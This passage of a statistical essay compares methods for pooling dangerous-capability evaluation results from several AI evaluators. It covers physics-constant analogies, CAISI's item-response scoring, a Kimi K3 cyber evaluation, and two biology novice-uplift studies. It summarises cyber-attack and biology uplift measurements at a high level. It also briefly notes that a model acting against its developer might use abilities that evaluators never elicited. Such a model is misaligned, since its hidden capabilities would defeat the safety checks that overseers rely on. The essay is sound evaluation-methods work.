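The group doesn't always apply the ratio. When Q/(k − 1) is very large, it may publish no average, or replace the calculated error with an educated guess. Q/(k − 1) is 25 for the scattered evaluators, so particle physicists might well refuse to average their results. When different techniques give different answers from the same data, the group often just quotes a range. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from one set of runs, resemble that case.

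The Particle Data Group also leaves some results out of its averages. Its *n MEAN LIFE* gives the average lifetime of a free neutron as 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds, with a scale factor of 1.8. This average covers eight of the nine best measurements, all of which used very slow, trapped neutrons. The ninth used a beam of neutrons, and the two techniques have given conflicting results for years. Including it would raise the average to 878.6 ± 0.6 seconds and the scale factor to 2.2.

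### How far laboratories understate their errors

The best-known disagreement is over the gravitational constant, G. CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for physical constants, uses 16 measurements of it. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculates that Q for these is about 196, when chance alone would give about 15. Birge's ratio is therefore 3.6. CODATA multiplies the errors by a slightly larger factor, 3.9, chosen so that no result is more than two enlarged errors from the recommended value. The current edition, *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), keeps that factor.

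Other constants need smaller corrections. *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (Jentschura, 2026) gives CODATA's factors as 2.5 for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, and 1.7 for frequencies measured in simple atoms. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) reports a Birge ratio of 2.31 for 17 measurements of the Planck constant.

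In *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019) call the missing part of the error "dark uncertainty", because it shows up only when someone compares independent results. They quote an earlier review, which points out that experimenters can allow only for the sources of error they know about. Several laboratories later found errors they had missed. One group's 1999 value of the gravitational constant, G, rose by more than three of its original standard errors after corrections for the air that its weights displaced and for the weights' uneven density. Another team had accidentally applied a density correction twice.

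AI evaluators could easily understate their errors by more than this. Physicists' stated errors normally allow for known systematic effects, while the standard error of a pass rate usually covers only random variation.

The Particle Data Group cites work by Barry Taylor showing that when physics results disagree, the majority are quite often the ones that are wrong. Taylor concluded that choosing which data to include matters more than choosing how to average them.

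Birge's ratio is itself uncertain. For 16 measurements of the gravitational constant G, Merkatas and colleagues estimated the right factor to be 3.5, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 4.6. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) describes a Bayesian version that allows for this uncertainty by multiplying Birge's ratio by √((k − 1)/(k − 3)), where k is the number of results. This extra factor is 1.07 for 16 results, 1.73 for four and infinite for three.

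### Random-effects pooling

Multiplying the errors makes sense if everyone is measuring the same thing and has understated their errors, but less sense if the true values differ. *An improved statistical treatment for radioassay-based background projection incorporating part-to-part variation* (2026) discusses this problem for the radioactivity of detector parts. Some physicists had used Birge's ratio to combine measurements of supposedly identical parts, although it was meant for measurements of a single quantity, and one piece of copper can be more radioactive than another.

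Random-effects pooling treats the differences as real. To estimate μ, the average across a wider population of evaluators, it adds the between-evaluator variance τ² to each result's own variance sᵢ². The usual estimate of τ² comes from a method that Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published in 1986:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

The numerator is the part of Q that chance doesn't explain, and the denominator converts it into a variance. If the result is negative, τ² counts as zero. For the scattered results,

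τ² = (50 − 2) / (3,333 − 1,111) = 0.0216

which matches the earlier estimate, so τ is again about 0.147. Each weight is now 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), or 1/0.0225 = 44.4, instead of 1,111. The combined standard error is 1/√133, or 0.087, and the interval is again 0.28 to 0.62.

Birge's ratio and random effects give the same interval here only because the evaluators have equal standard errors. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the evaluator that found 0.30 makes four times as many attempts, which halves its standard error to 0.015. With Birge's ratio, that evaluator still gets two thirds of the weight, so the pooled value is 0.375, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.53. With random effects, it gets barely more than a third of the weight, so the pooled value is 0.449, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.63.

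The choice of method also affects the estimate of the gravitational constant, G. Multiplying the errors gives 6.67429, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with a standard error of about 0.00013, according to Merkatas and colleagues. Random effects give 6.67399 with a standard error of 0.00025. The estimates differ partly because multiplying the errors leaves four of the less precise laboratories' results with almost no influence.

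Kumar found that a common factor fits the G measurements somewhat better than an added variance, though the comparison doesn't show that laboratories' errors work that way. For AI evaluators, an added variance seems more plausible, because making four times as many attempts halves the chance error but doesn't bring an evaluator's scaffold or scoring rules closer to anyone else's.

Researchers often use the DerSimonian–Laird method with very few studies. For example, *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) used it to pool four samples of Americans who decided how to divide other people's earnings. With so few studies, the standard interval is too narrow because it treats the estimate of τ² as exact.

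### The Hartung–Knapp correction

The Hartung–Knapp correction makes two changes. It calculates the standard error from the observed spread of the results,

SE² = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ)² / ((k − 1)Σwᵢ)

using the random-effects weights and the pooled value for μ. It also replaces 1.96 with a figure from the t distribution, which is larger when there are few results. For the scattered results, the standard error is still 0.087, but the multiplier for 2 degrees of freedom is 4.30. The interval becomes

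0.45 ± 4.30 × 0.087

or about 0.08 to 0.82.

With only two evaluators, the multiplier is 12.7, so results of 46% and 54% would give an interval that covers every possible pass rate. The interval narrows quickly as evaluators are added. With five evaluators and the same standard deviation as the three scattered results, 0.15, it would run from 0.26 to 0.64, half as wide as with three.

The correction can make the interval too narrow when results agree unusually well. For the close results (0.44, 0.45 and 0.46), it gives a standard error of 0.006 and an interval from 0.43 to 0.47, which is narrower than the interval from plain inverse-variance pooling. Three results with standard errors of 0.03 can easily be that close by chance. A common safeguard is to use the ordinary random-effects standard error whenever it is larger. The interval for the close results is then 0.38 to 0.52.

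### What would a fourth evaluator find?

All the intervals so far describe the average, μ. A prediction interval instead gives the range in which the true value of one further, similar evaluator would be expected to fall. It has to allow for the uncertainty in μ and for that evaluator's own difference from μ:

μ ± t√(τ² + SE²)

For the scattered results, the square root is 0.171. With 2 degrees of freedom, the interval runs from −0.28 to 1.18, so it covers every possible pass rate. The original formula uses k − 2 degrees of freedom, which leaves only one here and makes the interval even wider. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale keeps it between 0 and 1 and gives about 4% to 94%.

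Three evaluators who disagree this much therefore tell us almost nothing about what a fourth would find. Even if we knew that τ was exactly 0.147, the prediction interval would run from 0.12 to 0.78.

In April 2026, NIST published a new value of the gravitational constant, G, after spending ten years repeating a French experiment. To stop physicist Stephan Schlamminger from unconsciously steering towards the French value, a colleague subtracted a secret number from the weights of some of the masses. When Schlamminger learned the number, his result didn't match the French one. The published value is 0.0235% lower, a gap roughly ten times the French team's stated error.

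Kumar compared the new measurements with the older record, leaving out the French result because the two experiments shared a design. With all errors as stated, the new measurements were extremely unlikely. Tripling every error, as the older disagreements suggested, made the measurements unremarkable (p = 0.38), but tripling only the error of the historical average left a p-value of about one in four million. The new measurements fit the older record only when the new laboratory was also assumed to have understated its error. A prediction interval similarly allows for the new evaluator's own difference from μ.

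### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution for τ set before anyone sees the results, and then updates it with those results. This helps when there are few evaluators, because the prior can rule out absurd values. For example, pass rates can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, but a conventional 95% interval for τ based on the three scattered results runs from 0.07 to 0.94.

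The answer also depends on the prior for τ. The table compares three priors on the scattered results, treating all values of μ as equally likely beforehand. A half-normal prior is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, so it favours small values of τ. Its scale determines how quickly larger values become unlikely.

| Prior for τ | Most likely τ after seeing the results | 95% interval for μ |
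|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.21 to 0.69 |
| All values from 0 to 0.5 equally likely | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.77 |

The last interval is more than two and a half times as wide as the first, although both use the same results. The prior would matter much less with fifteen evaluators whose results were equally scattered. The most likely τ would be 0.12 with the first prior and 0.14 with the second.

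#### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that UK AISI has published for such models. It is designed for the small, expensive tests common in evaluations of AI agents, including tests with fewer than 20 data points. The software works with the counts of successes and failures, so it avoids the problems with estimated variances at success rates near 0% and 100%.

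One of their examples estimates how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet does on coding and reasoning questions. Each domain has its own success rate, and on the log-odds scale these rates come from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation the statistical model also estimates. This produces partial pooling, in which each domain's estimate moves partway towards the overall mean, and moves further when the domain has less data.

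The same would happen with evaluators. If τ were 0.147, the estimate for an evaluator that found 0.30 with a standard error of 0.03 would move only to 0.306. If that evaluator had made only 20 attempts, its estimate would move to about 0.35.

Claude succeeded on about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues' model puts overall performance halfway between the two domains, and the disagreement between them widens the interval enough to include both.

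Their hierarchy has levels for repeated attempts, questions, subdomains, domains and AI models, but not for the organisation that ran the test. Someone could add an evaluator level in the same way, but would have to choose its prior carefully. In the Claude example, the standard deviation between domains has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near a 50% pass rate. Thousands of questions were enough to estimate the two domains' success rates precisely despite this prior. Three evaluators would provide far less information about τ, and using the same prior for them would give an even narrower interval than the first row of the table.

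Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection that priors are subjective by noting that they are explicit, so other researchers can criticise them. They also recommend checking what a prior implies before using it. This is a fair defence of the method, but readers still need to know how much a different prior would change the result. For three evaluators, they can see this in a table like the one above, but not from I² or a single interval.

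### Keeping the evaluators' results separate

An average of 0.45 can be misleading if some evaluators found 0.30 and others 0.60. Linear pooling averages the evaluators' probability distributions instead of their results. If each evaluator's result is a bell curve around its estimate, the pooled distribution for the scattered results is

(1/3) × curve at 0.30 + (1/3) × curve at 0.45 + (1/3) × curve at 0.60

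This distribution has three separate peaks, each about eleven times as high as the valleys between them. Its central 95% runs from 0.26 to 0.64, similar to the random-effects interval, but its shape also shows that no evaluator got a result close to 0.375.

NIST's software for combining measurements includes linear pooling, and the Particle Data Group plots a similar curve when at least three reasonably precise experiments disagree noticeably. The group takes no numbers from these plots, but they show whether one result is far from the rest or the results split into groups, which Birge's ratio and τ² don't show.

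Linear pooling has a cost when evaluators agree. Random-effects pooling can become more precise with each new evaluator, but linear pooling describes what a randomly chosen member of the group would believe, and that doesn't become more certain as the group grows. It also gives almost no probability to values far from the existing results, so it can't replace a prediction interval. The methods compare as follows:

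| Method | Scattered results | Close results |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance | 0.42 to 0.48 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Birge's ratio (never below 1) | 0.28 to 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Random effects (DerSimonian–Laird) | 0.28 to 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Hartung–Knapp, with the safeguard | 0.08 to 0.82 | 0.38 to 0.52 |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 0.2 | 0.21 to 0.69 | 0.37 to 0.53 |
| Linear pooling | 0.26 to 0.64 | 0.39 to 0.51 |
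| Prediction interval | 0 to 1 | 0.38 to 0.52 |

Merkatas and colleagues propose a more flexible statistical model, which allows some results to have more dark uncertainty than others. They object that the usual methods penalise every laboratory equally, including those close to the consensus. For G, their model gives 6.67408 with a standard error of 0.00024. But even with only two levels of dark uncertainty, it would have six unknowns for three evaluators, so it isn't practical for most AI models.

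### Objections to random effects

#### Few evaluators give a poor estimate of τ²

With two to five evaluators, the estimate of τ² can be far too low or far too high. Suppose three evaluators each have a standard error of 0.03 and the true τ is 0.05. The DerSimonian–Laird estimate will be zero about 23% of the time, and random-effects pooling will then give the same narrow interval as inverse-variance pooling. Even with five evaluators as scattered as those in the invented example, τ could be anywhere between about 0.08 and 0.43.

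Hartung–Knapp and Bayesian models allow for this uncertainty, but their intervals are very wide or depend strongly on the prior. It seems more reasonable to see an interval from 0.08 to 0.82 as a correct description of how little we can learn about μ from three discordant results than as a failure of the method. Inverse-variance pooling avoids the problem only by assuming that τ² is zero or by estimating a quantity other than μ.

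#### Small tests get more weight

Adding τ² makes the weights more equal. If one evaluator makes about 1,100 attempts, with a standard error of 0.015, and another makes 25, with a standard error of 0.10, inverse-variance pooling gives the first about 44 times the weight of the second. With a τ² of 0.0216, that ratio falls to about 1.4. If the small test was also carelessly run, it can now shift the average a lot.

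If evaluators' true values differ, though, this is the right way to estimate μ, because even a huge test measures only one evaluator's true value, however precisely. The method doesn't account for whether a small test is also a bad one. This matters in cases like the magnesium trials mentioned earlier, where the small trials suggested a benefit that the large ones didn't find. Relying on a small weight to limit a bad test's effect works only if the test is small, so an analyst who doubts a test should decide whether to include it before seeing how it affects the average, and report the result with and without it.

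#### Evaluators are not a random sample

Random-effects models treat the evaluators as random draws from a larger population, but METR and UK AISI were not chosen that way. Kumar makes a similar point about G, describing the archive as a curated historical record, so the fitted scale is a property of that record.

The model can be reasonable even without random sampling if, before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect one evaluator's true value to be higher than another's. Statisticians call such evaluators exchangeable. But we often do have reason to expect a difference, because developers and outsiders have different incentives, and the comparisons from 2024 and 2025 suggested that developers sometimes got lower scores on dangerous capabilities. A model could include a separate term for developers, but with one developer and two outsiders there would be almost no data for estimating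 that term.

In that situation, it is safer to treat τ as describing how much these evaluators differ. Making a prediction for a new evaluator then also requires judging that it resembles these.

#### Shared bias stays hidden

None of these methods can detect an error that all the evaluators share. If weak elicitation lowered all three scattered results by 0.20, the correct average would be 0.65, outside the random-effects interval of 0.28 to 0.62. The bias wouldn't change Q or τ², because the gaps between the results would stay the same.

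A shared automated grader could make evaluators agree even when their results are biased. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) asked AI models to judge which of two short texts was funnier. One model, Perplexity Decider, changed its choice less than 0.1% of the time when they repeated the same request. They also tested requests claiming that 80% of readers preferred one of the texts. Switching which text the claim favored changed the model's choice in 40.4% of cases. Evaluators who used such a grader with the same misleading cue would agree almost perfectly, and all of these methods would then give a narrower interval.

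## Has anyone pooled dangerous-capability results, and what happens when one tries?

No one seems to have published an analysis that pools separate dangerous-capability results from several evaluators, by inverse variance or any other method. Instead, one institute sometimes combines results from many tests it ran itself, or two institutes run one set of tests together.

The nearest research also combines results across tests, not across evaluators. The forum post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts about 40 benchmarks on a single scale. It also describes work by Spagliardi and colleagues (2026), who fitted a similar statistical model to existing safety benchmark results. They found that choosing each AI model's questions adaptively could recover the full ranking of models at less than a fifth of the usual cost.

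### How CAISI combines benchmarks

CAISI bases its method on item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same exam results. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each AI model has a capability c and each task has a difficulty d. The chance that the model succeeds at the task is

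p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d))

An AI model succeeds half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its capability is one unit higher. Software finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. The AI models don't all have to attempt the same tasks, as long as their tasks overlap enough. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the statistical model to estimate that it would score 32% on the full set.

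CAISI then rescales the capabilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, with a 95% interval of ±28. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, we would expect Opus 4.6 to succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

In that evaluation, the benchmarks within each domain had equal weight, and so did the five domains. If every problem had counted equally instead, the 489 problems in SWE-Bench Verified would have had about 16 times the weight of the 30 problems in one of the mathematics benchmarks. Like the unweighted average of evaluators discussed earlier, this rule keeps the result from depending on who wrote the most questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a separate calculation for cyber capabilities that uses only cyber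 benchmarks.

The basic form of this method ignores disagreement in much the same way as inverse-variance pooling. If several AI models attempt the same tasks, each model's estimated capability depends only on how many tasks it solves, not on which ones. If we take the difficulties as known, the standard error is

1/√Σp(1 − p)

which also doesn't depend on which tasks the model solved. A model that solves the easy half of a test and a model that solves a random half get the same capability and the same standard error, although the second model fits the assumption of a single capability much worse.

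CAISI's results contain this kind of disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 32% on the hacking puzzles, where Opus scored 46%. The overall scores, 800 and 999, don't show this. CAISI modifies the basic method by using equal weights, and its intervals may allow for more uncertainty than the formula does. In May 2026, CAISI said it planned to publish a fuller account.

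It is also unclear how well the method suits AI models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers than the human exams the standard tools were built for. Models' capabilities may also cluster rather than follow a smooth distribution. CAISI's overall calculation for GLM-5.2 used 35 models as test-takers.

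#### Why this isn't pooling across evaluators

CAISI's statistical model has no term for the evaluator. CAISI used the same scaffolding and controlled the token budgets across benchmarks to keep the results comparable. It notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. If someone added other evaluators' results without correcting for this difference, a model tested by CAISI would look worse than an equally capable model tested elsewhere. A term for each evaluator could correct a constant difference in scores, but it would depend on the same assumptions as linking evaluators through shared models.

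When CAISI has had both its own results and a developer's, it has shown them side by side. V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models by DeepSeek's results and about eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't choose them for their results. Averaging the two lags would give five months, which neither set of benchmarks supports.

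### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 on two cyber evaluations. The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark that gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for intermediate steps.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model for cyber tasks. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The gap was wider for the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

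The second evaluation was UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. An interval suited to such small counts puts its true completion rate between about 2% and 40%.

The institutes also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability using item response theory. Because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, they ran only a few tests and based this estimate on ExploitBench alone. The estimate's interval was wider than those of the other models, whose estimates used more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity. In a simple case where a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, 41 tasks give a 95% interval of about ±106 points on CAISI's scale, while 410 tasks give about ±34.

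The interval widens because there are fewer tasks, not because the results disagree. With one benchmark, the institutes can't estimate how much Kimi K3's capability varies between areas of cybersecurity. If the model were unusually weak at attacking browsers, its overall cyber score would be too low, and the wider interval would cover that error only by chance.

Like the earlier exercise by three institutes, this was joint measurement, so there is no between-evaluator variance to estimate.

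ExploitBench does allow one small comparison between reports. On July 8, CAISI gave GLM-5.2's score as 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint report, first published on July 23, gave 24% without explaining the change. If both scores have the same standard error, the gap between them is about twice the standard error of their difference. The gap is also about a third as large as Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, even though CAISI took part in both evaluations and used the same benchmark.

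The standard error of 0.9 may also be too small. CAISI's standard errors for all four models it tested on ExploitBench match the simple formula for 1,968 independent results, the total from 41 tasks with 16 scored steps each, repeated three times. If CAISI calculated the errors this way, it treated the steps of a single attack as independent, although a model that reaches the later steps has usually completed the earlier ones.

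### Two studies of novices in biology

We can try pooling two separate reports, the 2026 biology studies from the first section. Both compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 people on eight sets of tasks done on a computer. Ten of them, with mostly non-scientific backgrounds such as English literature or film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long coding task, either with or without AI. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

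*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* randomly assigned 153 people to two groups and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants got goals but no instructions, so they had to find methods and choose materials themselves. The staff who assessed the products didn't know which group each participant was in.

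The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) managed this, compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, so the trial was much less informative than they expected. They then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

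The designs compare as follows:

| | On-screen study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57, with varied backgrounds | 153, mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields |
| Tasks | Questions, analysis and coding | Physical laboratory work |
| Measure of success | Accuracy of answers | Quality of laboratory products |
| Success without AI | about 5% | 6.6% for the core tasks |
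| AI models | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models from 2025 | Mostly the same models, plus GPT-5 from the sixth week |
| Reported effect | Odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | Risk ratio of 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |

### Pooling the two results

Neither research team combined its result with the other's, so the following calculation is an illustration. It treats the trial's Bayesian interval as an ordinary confidence interval.

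The natural logarithms of the two ratios are 1.43 and 0.28, with standard errors of about 0.245 and 0.313. The weights are therefore 16.7 and 10.2, and the pooled logarithm is

(16.7 × 1.43 + 10.2 × 0.28) / 26.9 = 0.99

which converts back to a ratio of 2.7, with an interval from 1.8 to 3.9. Neither study's own estimate is inside that interval. Q is 8.4 on 1 degree of freedom, which chance alone would exceed about once in 260 trials. Random-effects pooling gives 2.4, with an interval from 0.8 to 7.3.

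But the first study's 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the trial's 1.32 is a risk ratio, which compares the chances of success directly. The abstract of the on-screen study describes its figure as "4.16× more accurate", so it would be easy to miss the difference. To convert an odds ratio to a risk ratio, we need the success rate without AI, p₀:

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

With a p₀ of 5%, the odds ratio of 4.16 becomes a risk ratio of about 3.6, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3. This treats the 5% as exact. The results before and after the conversion are:

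| | Published figures | Both as risk ratios |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen study | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | 3.6 (2.4–5.3) |
| Laboratory trial | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| Inverse-variance pooling | 2.7 (1.8–3.9) | 2.7 (1.9–3.7) |
| Q | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Random-effects pooling | 2.4 (0.8–7.3) | 2.2 (0.8–6.0) |

The pooled value hardly changes, because the conversion lowers the on-screen estimate but also narrows its interval, which gives it more weight. The inverse-variance interval now barely includes the on-screen study's estimate but still excludes the trial's. The disagreement remains, since Q would exceed 7.3 by chance only about once in 140 times.

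The random-effects interval includes both estimates, but with only two results, the Hartung–Knapp correction widens it to a range of 0.004 to about 1,300. We can't estimate the average effect across a wider population of studies from two that disagree this much.

#### The answer depends on which result we choose

The laboratory trial also reported several other results, and someone pooling the studies could reasonably have chosen a different one. With the on-screen result expressed as a risk ratio, inverse-variance pooling gives:

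| Result taken from the laboratory trial | Trial's risk ratio | Pooled with the on-screen study |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 3.1 (2.1–4.5) |
| Completing the core tasks, from the statistical model | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) | 2.7 (1.9–3.7) |
| Growing cells, as observed | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 1.7 (1.4–2.1) |

The least favourable result for AI gives the highest pooled value. Very few people completed all three core tasks, so the observed ratio is very imprecise and the on-screen study gets about 90% of the weight. Many more people succeeded at growing cells, so that result is precise and gets most of the weight. The first and last intervals barely overlap, although both come from the same two studies.

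The pooled value also depends on what kinds of studies people have run. UK AISI's experiment with written virology protocols, described in the first section, found an odds ratio of 4.7. Adding it to the two published figures would raise the pooled value from 2.7 to 3.3. Written work would then have more weight in the average, although the experiment adds no evidence about laboratory work.

### Why the two ratios differ

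The laboratory trial was small for the effect it was designed to detect, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The researchers calculated that they had about a 73% chance of detecting a threefold increase in the odds of completing the core tasks. They would have been more likely to detect an increase as large as the on-screen study's.

The choice of AI models probably explains little of it either, because both groups of novices had access to leading mid-2025 models from the same three companies. Safeguards don't seem to be the reason, because the laboratory researchers used models without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), and about 90% of the on-screen participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

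The tasks differ much more. A participant working on screen only has to get the right answer, while one in the laboratory also has to keep cells alive and free of contamination. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. In the DNA task, the models also often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

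The laboratory trial also included much of what the on-screen study measured, since participants had to look up how to do the work and plan it themselves. AI may have helped them a lot with that part without getting many more of them to the end. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people with AI than without it reached the step. The on-screen study therefore measures something closer to one component of the work, while the trial's main outcome measures whether people could complete a long sequence of steps.

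Moving from a screen to a laboratory can't be the only cause, because the effects also varied widely within the on-screen study. On a test of virology troubleshooting, people scored an average of 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. On a long virology design task, they scored slightly lower with AI, 0.534 against 0.582. The researchers suggest that AI didn't help there because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's benefit on other tasks may have come from helping people find the right information.

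The success rate without AI also limits how large a risk ratio can be. In the trial, 55% of people without AI managed to grow cells, so even perfect success with AI would have given a ratio of only 1.8, well below the on-screen ratio of 3.6.

The participants differed too, but the two studies can't separate the effect of this difference from the other causes. Half the people in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, while the people answering most of the on-screen questions had studied subjects such as communications and psychology. People with less background knowledge might gain more from AI, or they might be worse at recognising its mistakes. The researchers found no clear sign in the laboratory trial that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells.

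Estimating the gap is more useful than estimating the average. The on-screen risk ratio is about 2.7 times the laboratory one, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 5.6. (The pooled value is also 2.7, by coincidence.) This gives a rough idea of how much an on-screen test might overstate AI's benefit in a laboratory, although with only two studies we can't say how much of the gap each cause explains.

### Pooling tasks within one trial

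The laboratory researchers also pooled some results. They got the 1.32 from a hierarchical Bayesian model that combines the five tasks by partial pooling. The model includes a skill level for each participant, because someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at another. The researchers compared four statistical models and chose this one because it best predicted held-out results.

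They also used it to predict the effect of AI on a new task of the same kind. The predicted risk ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval allows for differences between tasks, just as a prediction interval for a new evaluator allows for differences between evaluators.

Plain inverse-variance pooling of the five observed risk ratios would have given a very different answer, 1.11, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.27. The task of measuring small volumes would have received 64% of the weight. About four fifths of both groups passed it, which made its ratio precise but left AI little room to improve the result. This calculation also wrongly treats the five tasks as independent, although the same people did all of them.

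The researchers had a better basis for pooling than someone combining the two published studies. Every task had the same participants, laboratory, AI models and assessors, and random assignment made the two groups comparable. They also had each person's results, so they could allow for the correlation between tasks. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and five tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies. The prediction of 1.42 applies to similar tasks in a similar laboratory, and no one could have predicted from the trial's data the 3.6 that other researchers found on screen.

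## Is an average what a safety decision needs?

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what an attacker could get it to do. If some evaluators got much less out of the model than a determined attacker would, the pooled average will be too low, however precise it is.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that breaks into a simulated network can do so under those conditions, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have been given a poor scaffold or too small a budget. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it could be. They cite Meta's cyber tests, on which the score rose from 5% to 100%. A new scaffold brought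 it to 71% even with a single attempt.

We can write the argument as a formula. Let c be the pass rate that the best possible elicitation would achieve on a set of tasks. Evaluator i's true pass rate is then

θᵢ = c − gᵢ

where gᵢ is the evaluator's elicitation gap, which can't be negative. Pooling estimates the weighted average of the θᵢ, which is

c − Σwᵢgᵢ / Σwᵢ

This is below c unless every gap is zero. The highest true pass rate is c minus the smallest gap, so it is at least as close to c as any average of those rates.

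A model's success on a test is also limited evidence. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on similar questions, but real attacks aren't drawn from that set. The model might do better in the real world, where it can try approaches that the test ruled out, or worse if, for example, no one was defending the test network.

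OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly treats evaluation results as lower bounds on capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on it, objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". A developer who wants to release a model has to argue that it can't do something, and a lower bound can't establish that.

Failed attempts can support an upper bound on an attacker's chance of success if the evaluator is at least as good as the attacker at eliciting the model's abilities. If such an evaluator sees no successes in 100 independent attempts, the attacker's chance per attempt on those tasks is probably below 3%, since a 3% chance would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for human misuse. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, and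 that evaluators lose most of their advantage once anyone can download the model. They consider the reasoning unsafe when the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

### A large test with weak elicitation

Suppose evaluator A uses a basic scaffold and sees 160 successes in 1,600 attempts, or 10%. Evaluator B spends weeks improving the scaffold and sees 50 successes in 100 attempts, or 50%. This example, like all the numerical examples in this section, is invented.

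A's standard error is 0.0075 and B's is 0.05, so the weights are 17,778 and 400. The pooled value is

(17,778 × 0.10 + 400 × 0.50) / 18,178 = 0.109

with an interval from 9.4% to 12.3%. A gets 98% of the weight, although B's test is a much better guide to what a skilled attacker could do. If A made 6,400 attempts instead and again found 10%, the pooled value would fall to 10.2%. The extra weight that the formula gives to low pass rates isn't the main problem, because dividing total successes by total attempts still gives only 12.4%.

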